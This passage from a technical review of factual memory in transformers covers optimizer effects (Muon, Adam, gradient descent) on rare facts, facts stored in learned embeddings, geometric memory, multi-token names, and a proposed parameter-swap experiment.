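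In a second experiment, the researchers tested rare facts directly. They trained a model of the same size on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, who appeared with frequencies that followed a power law. The model quickly learned facts about the most common people whether it was trained with Muon, Adam or gradient descent with momentum. For rare people, Adam worked better than gradient descent, and Muon worked clearly better than Adam. Using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices kept most of this benefit, while using it only for the query and key matrices helped little.

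Their theory explains the difference for the case of perpendicular embeddings and two groups of facts, one common and one rare. If 20 percent of the facts make up 80 percent of the data, each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. With 1,000 facts, a single step of gradient descent that raises the probability of the correct answer to 90 percent for common facts leaves it at 0.2 percent for rare ones. A single Muon step raises it to about 90 percent for both groups. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to several levels of frequency, also with perpendicular embeddings.

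Adam is harder to analyse. Without its running averages, it changes every entry of the matrix by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of that entry's gradient, so the result depends on which coordinates the embeddings use. If no two embeddings share a nonzero coordinate, this version of Adam learns all facts equally well. For some other perpendicular embeddings, the worst-learned fact can lag far behind the best. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change how well gradient descent or Muon learns each fact.

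Kim and colleagues' copying task gives further evidence that uneven frequencies cause Muon's advantage over Adam. When all tokens were equally common in training, the two optimizers performed about equally well. As the exponent of the power law for token frequencies increased, AdamW's accuracy on evenly distributed test data fell sharply, while Muon's changed much less.

### When every fact is equally common

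Muon can help even when all facts are equally common. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, each pairing of one of S subjects with one of R relations appears equally often and has its own answer. But if there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often than each relation, and this imbalance causes the relation-first plateau described earlier.

The paper analyses a single attention head with perpendicular embeddings, in the limit of very small steps. It compares how long the subject part and the relation part of the prediction take to reach the same accuracy.

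| Optimizer | Subject time divided by relation time |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | about sqrt(S/R) |
| Muon | about 1 |
| Adam, using only signs | between 1/sqrt(S) and sqrt(R) in the cases studied |

With 64 subjects and 16 relations, subjects take about twice as long to learn as relations under gradient descent. The gradient of the output-value matrix has a larger coefficient for relations than for subjects, and Muon makes the two coefficients equal. Adam's behavior again depends on the choice of coordinates, and with some embeddings the model learns the subjects first.

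Muon also avoids the late slowdown of gradient descent. With gradient descent, the error at time t falls only slightly faster than 1/t. Muon restores the size of the update at every step, and its error falls exponentially in a power of t.

The researchers then trained a Pythia language model with 35 million parameters on 8,192 invented people with six attributes each, or 49,152 equally common facts. With gradient descent, the model kept mixing up the people until about step 10,000. Muon reduced these errors much earlier, and AdamW was in between. After step 30,000, all three had similar accuracy, so Muon saved training time in this experiment but didn't let the model store more facts. Muon shortened the plateau, but mixing up people remained the main source of error under all three optimizers, so the two parts were still not equally easy.

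All the theories in this section keep the embeddings fixed, and those of Kim and Wang also treat each fact as unrelated to the others. In real data, facts often share structure, and learning common patterns first may help a model find it. *Muon Learns Facts Better* cites a 2026 study of simplified networks in which Muon removed gradient descent's tendency to learn simple patterns first. In some tasks, this made it harder for the network to find representations shared across tasks, or led it to rely on misleading features.

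## Do learned embeddings take over the storing of facts?

Learned embeddings largely take over the storing of facts in small transformers where every name is a single token. Most of the theory so far fixes the embeddings at random values, so only the weights can store facts. When the embeddings can also change, training writes each subject's facts into its embedding, and the feed-forward layer only has to pick out the requested one. Large language models can't store most facts this way, because many names span several tokens and have no embedding of their own. Their early layers may instead build similar vectors for those names.

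### An embedding that contains the answers

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies N subjects and R relations. Each relation randomly matches the subjects with the same N attributes, so Paris can be both a place of birth and a place of death. A model that only adds up scores fails here, as in the example of Ada and Ben.

The construction gives each attribute a code, a list of 6 log₂ N entries, each 1 or −1. A subject's embedding is a stack of R blocks, one per relation, and each block holds the code of the subject's answer to that relation. The embedding is therefore a sum of R attribute vectors, each in its own part of the space. The embedding of relation number r is zero except for its last coordinate, which equals r.

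Take two relations, birthplace (1) and place of death (2), and suppose Ada was born in Paris and died in London. With codes shortened to two entries, (1, −1) for Paris and (1, 1) for London, the embeddings are

e_Ada = (1, −1, 1, 1, 0)

e_death = (0, 0, 0, 0, 2)

Attention adds them to get (1, −1, 1, 1, 2). For block b, the feed-forward layer computes a penalty of 2|r − b| from the last coordinate. It then replaces each entry v of the block with ReLU(v − penalty) − ReLU(−v − penalty).

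| Block | Entries | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | (1, −1) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| Place of death | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |

The sum of the blocks is (1, 1), which scores 2 for London and 0 for Paris. A penalty of 0 leaves a block unchanged, and a penalty of 2 or more erases it. The layer's weights contain nothing about Ada or either city. To change where Ada died, we only have to rewrite the second block of e_Ada.

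The embedding dimension is 6R log₂ N + 1, and the number of neurons is also of order R log N. For N = 4,096 subjects and R = 16 relations, each code has 72 entries and the embedding dimension is 1,153. The proof shows that codes exist with a dot product of at most 54 between any two different ones. A code's dot product with itself is 72, so the right attribute always gets the highest score. In a second version, R attention heads do the selecting and the model needs no feed-forward layer.

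### The facts move, but the parameters remain

A dimension that grows with log N does not escape the lower bound on storage, because the embedding table has a row for every subject. The table contains about 6NR log₂ N numbers, while the NR random answers amount to roughly NR log₂ N bits. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the total parameter count as similar to that of a model with fixed embeddings. The facts are now stored in the table instead of the weights, as in the experiments of Basareh and colleagues.

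Storing facts in an embedding table instead of feed-forward layers can save computation, because a model reads only one row of the table for each token but multiplies every token's vector by all the weights of a feed-forward layer.

### Does gradient descent find this solution?

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models with the input embeddings frozen at their random starting values.

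| Test | Learned embeddings | Frozen embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension that was enough for 16 relations | 128 | 512 |
| Growth of the smallest sufficient dimension | log N | N or sqrt(N) |
| Reading answers from subject embeddings | Nearly perfect | Chance |
| Unchanged layer given new facts | Substantial accuracy | Near chance |

They measured the growth in the second row with eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects. With frozen embeddings, the dimension d grew in proportion to N when the feed-forward layer had 64 neurons, and in proportion to sqrt(N) when it had 4d neurons. In both cases the number of feed-forward weights grew in proportion to N, as the theory of fixed embeddings predicts.

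Counting bits also suggests that the feed-forward layer no longer stores the facts. With 16 relations and d = 64, the model with learned embeddings answered 99 percent of questions correctly. Each of the 65,536 facts contains more than 10 bits, but the layer has only 32,768 weights, so it would have to store more than 20 bits per weight. The transformers in earlier experiments stored at most about 4 bits per parameter.

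To read the embeddings, the researchers fitted one linear map per relation on some subjects and tested it on others. The facts are random, so a map can find an unseen subject's answer only if the embedding contains it. They then used the maps in reverse, making the smallest change to a subject's vector that should replace one answer, and checked whether the model gave the new answer while keeping its other answers. It did both well whenever d was large enough. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used whichever number of directions from each map gave the best result.

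The swap test is the most convincing. The researchers drew a new set of facts, used the linear maps to compute subject embeddings that encode them, and left everything else in the model unchanged. The frozen feed-forward layer then answered many questions about facts it had never been trained on, which a layer that stored the old pairs could not do. The comparison with frozen embeddings adds less, since those models have no useful linear maps from which to compute new embeddings.

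Dugan and colleagues had earlier made the opposite swap, and the answers followed the replaced feed-forward layer. A transformer can evidently work either way, depending partly on which parameters training can change.

At d = 48, the model was too small and reached 59 percent accuracy. 84 percent of its errors were another attribute of the same subject, such as Ada's birthplace instead of her place of death. The share was 39 percent in a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues compare these errors to a language model confusing one capital with another, but that mistake is closer to giving the right relation for a similar subject, which made up less than 5 percent of errors.

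### Questions that take several steps

Answering "Who is the mother of x's wife?" takes two steps, or hops. A model that answers directly reads x's embedding but not the wife's, so the facts about her must be stored in x's embedding or in the weights. With R relations, there are R^k k-hop questions about each subject. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a lower bound on the trade-off between these two options and give constructions for both extremes. The table shows how the constructions' sizes grow, omitting constant factors.

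| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | Feed-forward width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, facts in the weights | k | k + log N + log R | NR |
| Direct answer, all answers in the embedding | k | R^k log N + k | R^k log N |
| Intermediate answers written out | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

For 16 relations and four hops, a subject's embedding in the second row has to hold 65,536 answers. If the model writes out the steps, each embedding has to hold only 16. Once the model has written the wife's name, that name is a token in the text, and the model can read its embedding to find the mother. Each step is then a one-hop question that the model can answer from the same table.

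In experiments with 2,048 subjects and d = 256, one-layer models that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect for up to four hops and 16 relations. Without the steps, accuracy fell sharply as hops and relations increased. With frozen embeddings, the models failed in nearly all settings, even when they wrote out the steps.

The comparison between direct and written answers isn't quite even. The models that answered directly received no training signal for the intermediate answers, and they had only one layer, whereas both direct constructions use k layers. The results confirm that writing out steps helps, but they don't show that embedding size is the only reason.

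### Embeddings that reflect connections never seen together

Learned embeddings can also relate items that never occur together in training. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root. The training data contained every link between neighbouring nodes, in both directions. For 75 percent of the paths, they also trained the transformers to predict the first node after the root when given the node at the far end.

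The models then answered the same question about the remaining paths, having seen only the individual links in them. Accuracy reached 100 percent in some settings, and the graphs had as many as 50,000 nodes.

Storing pairs does not easily explain this. A matrix of links returns only a node's neighbours, so on a path of ten links the model would have to chain about ten lookups in a single pass. Learning such a chain from the final answer alone should be very hard, because a chain with one wrong step scores no better than one with ten wrong steps, so the gradient provides little signal. Models with frozen embeddings did fail at this task.

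After training, the two ends of a path had more similar embeddings than nodes on different paths, so the model could simply choose the root's neighbour most similar to the given node. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory. In its simplest form, the score of node v after node u is the dot product of their embeddings, with no matrix W between them. In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, by contrast, an embedding holds only the subject's own facts.

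Several obvious explanations for this geometry failed:

- The questions about paths don't cause it. Training on links alone produced the same similarities.
- Lack of room doesn't force it. In tests on small graphs, the same architectures could store all the links with frozen embeddings.
- It isn't easier to learn. On small graphs, gradient descent found the pairwise solution in two steps, while the geometry took about 100.
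- It isn't much more compact. For sparse graphs like these, the pairwise solution is at most about twice as complex.

A simpler model with only embeddings gives a partial explanation. Its training favours the top eigenvectors of the table of links, which are the directions the table stretches most. Following five links in a row corresponds to multiplying five copies of the table together, so a direction with twice the eigenvalue of another becomes 32 times as strong. The top eigenvectors therefore summarize distant connections. It is still unknown why training favours them even when the embeddings have room for all the others.

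The geometry doesn't always appear. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained small transformers to memorize which nodes follow which in graphs of 60 nodes. All the models were over 99.9 percent accurate. The correlation between distances in the final layer and distances in the graph was 0.04 for chains and cycles, but 0.63 for small-world graphs, which combine local links with random shortcuts.

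A model can therefore memorize perfectly without this kind of map. But a distance measure can miss structure. In some of the models Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained, neighbouring nodes were far apart and nodes two links apart were close together, in a regular zigzag that still encoded the graph.

### Names without an embedding of their own

Nearly all these experiments give each entity its own token. In a language model, "Mandelbrot" may be split into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", and the embedding of "t" is the same in every text, so it can't contain Mandelbrot's birthplace. The embedding table is also small. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so its input embeddings make up about 2 percent of its parameters.

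The early layers therefore have to combine the pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this by splitting ordinary words ("table" into "ta" and "ble", for example) and comparing the result with the model's vector for the whole word. In the second layer of Llama 2 7B, a few attention heads carry information from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece. In twelve models, this combining happened mainly in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers.

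Busigin and Pinter argue that this feed-forward step isn't a discrete key-value lookup, because scaling its output changed the result smoothly. The smooth change rules out an all-or-nothing switch, but it is weaker evidence against a distributed memory, whose output is a weighted sum of stored values and should also respond smoothly. Their method requires single-token words, so it leaves out names like "Mandelbrot". *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that "France" is much easier to recover from its vector than "Mandelbrot" is from the vector at its last token, "t", and that middle layers give better results.

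When a name has several tokens, the weights of the early layers must link that combination of tokens to the facts. This is associative storage, even if the stored value is a sum of attribute vectors like e_Ada. Later layers could then select from that sum, so the two accounts would describe successive stages of the same process. Ravfogel and colleagues also expect their structure to appear in the middle layers for such names.

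Their preliminary tests on pretrained models are consistent with this. They fitted linear maps from a subject's vector to the output embedding of the answer's first token. On a set of Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the maps ranked the right answer first 53 to 55 percent of the time in three models, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy was lower at the embeddings and peaked about three quarters of the way through the network.

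However, both accounts predict this, because an associative memory in the early layers would write the same readable answers into the subject's vector. Real facts are also partly guessable, since a map trained on other people can learn that an Italian-sounding name suggests the Italian language.

To retrieve some facts, other tokens apparently also need information from earlier versions of the subject's vector, so selecting from the finished vector is not the whole mechanism. Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers a subject's finished vector but replaced all its earlier versions with those of a different subject. Llama 3.1 8B then failed to give the right answer for 45 percent of facts, and Qwen3 8B for 56 percent.

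Some newer architectures give sequences of tokens their own rows in a large learned table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a module that uses the last few tokens to find rows in such a table. The model's current vector controls how much of the result to add. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses Engram in two of its blocks, and the original module adds more of the result when a name spans several tokens. In such models, learned tables could hold a larger share of the facts.

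### What fixed embeddings still explain

Dugan and colleagues point out that the theory of fixed embeddings can still describe a single feed-forward layer, whose key and value embeddings come from the transformer around it. Given those vectors, researchers can use the theory to study how many pairs the layer can link.

The assumption that the vectors are random is harder to defend. Vural and colleagues assume that embeddings overlap only by chance, but training makes them overlap in ways that reflect the facts. We also can't use a capacity limit for random vectors to predict how training will divide the facts between embeddings and weights.

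Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers mix both kinds of memory, because the transformers' geometry is less orderly than that of models with only embeddings. They also think the associative view is sufficient for unrelated facts. They don't yet know how to separate the two kinds of memory in a deep network.

### An experiment to separate them

One way to test this would be to train two copies of a large pretrained model on the same invented people, but with different random facts. Some names should be one token long and others several tokens long. The experimenters would then swap one part at a time between the copies and see which set of facts the answers match.

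| Exchanged part that the answers follow | Where the facts are |
|---|---|
| Embedding table | In the embeddings |
| Early layers | In early weights, which build the subject's vector |
| Later layers | In later weights, which link subject and relation to the answer |

If no single part determines which copy's facts the model recalls, the facts are spread over several parts. Exchanging parts could also damage the model because parts trained separately may not work together. To measure how much damage to expect, a third copy could be trained on the same facts as one of the others, but in a different order, and parts exchanged between those two.

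The swap test could then check whether the later layers are generic selectors. Experimenters would use linear maps to compute subject vectors that encode new random facts, insert these vectors at a middle layer, and ask the model about several relations in different wordings. Unlike in ROME edits, the vectors would come only from maps fitted to other people and would not be optimized to produce the new answers. If the model gave the new answers with its later layers unchanged, those layers could not be storing the new facts.
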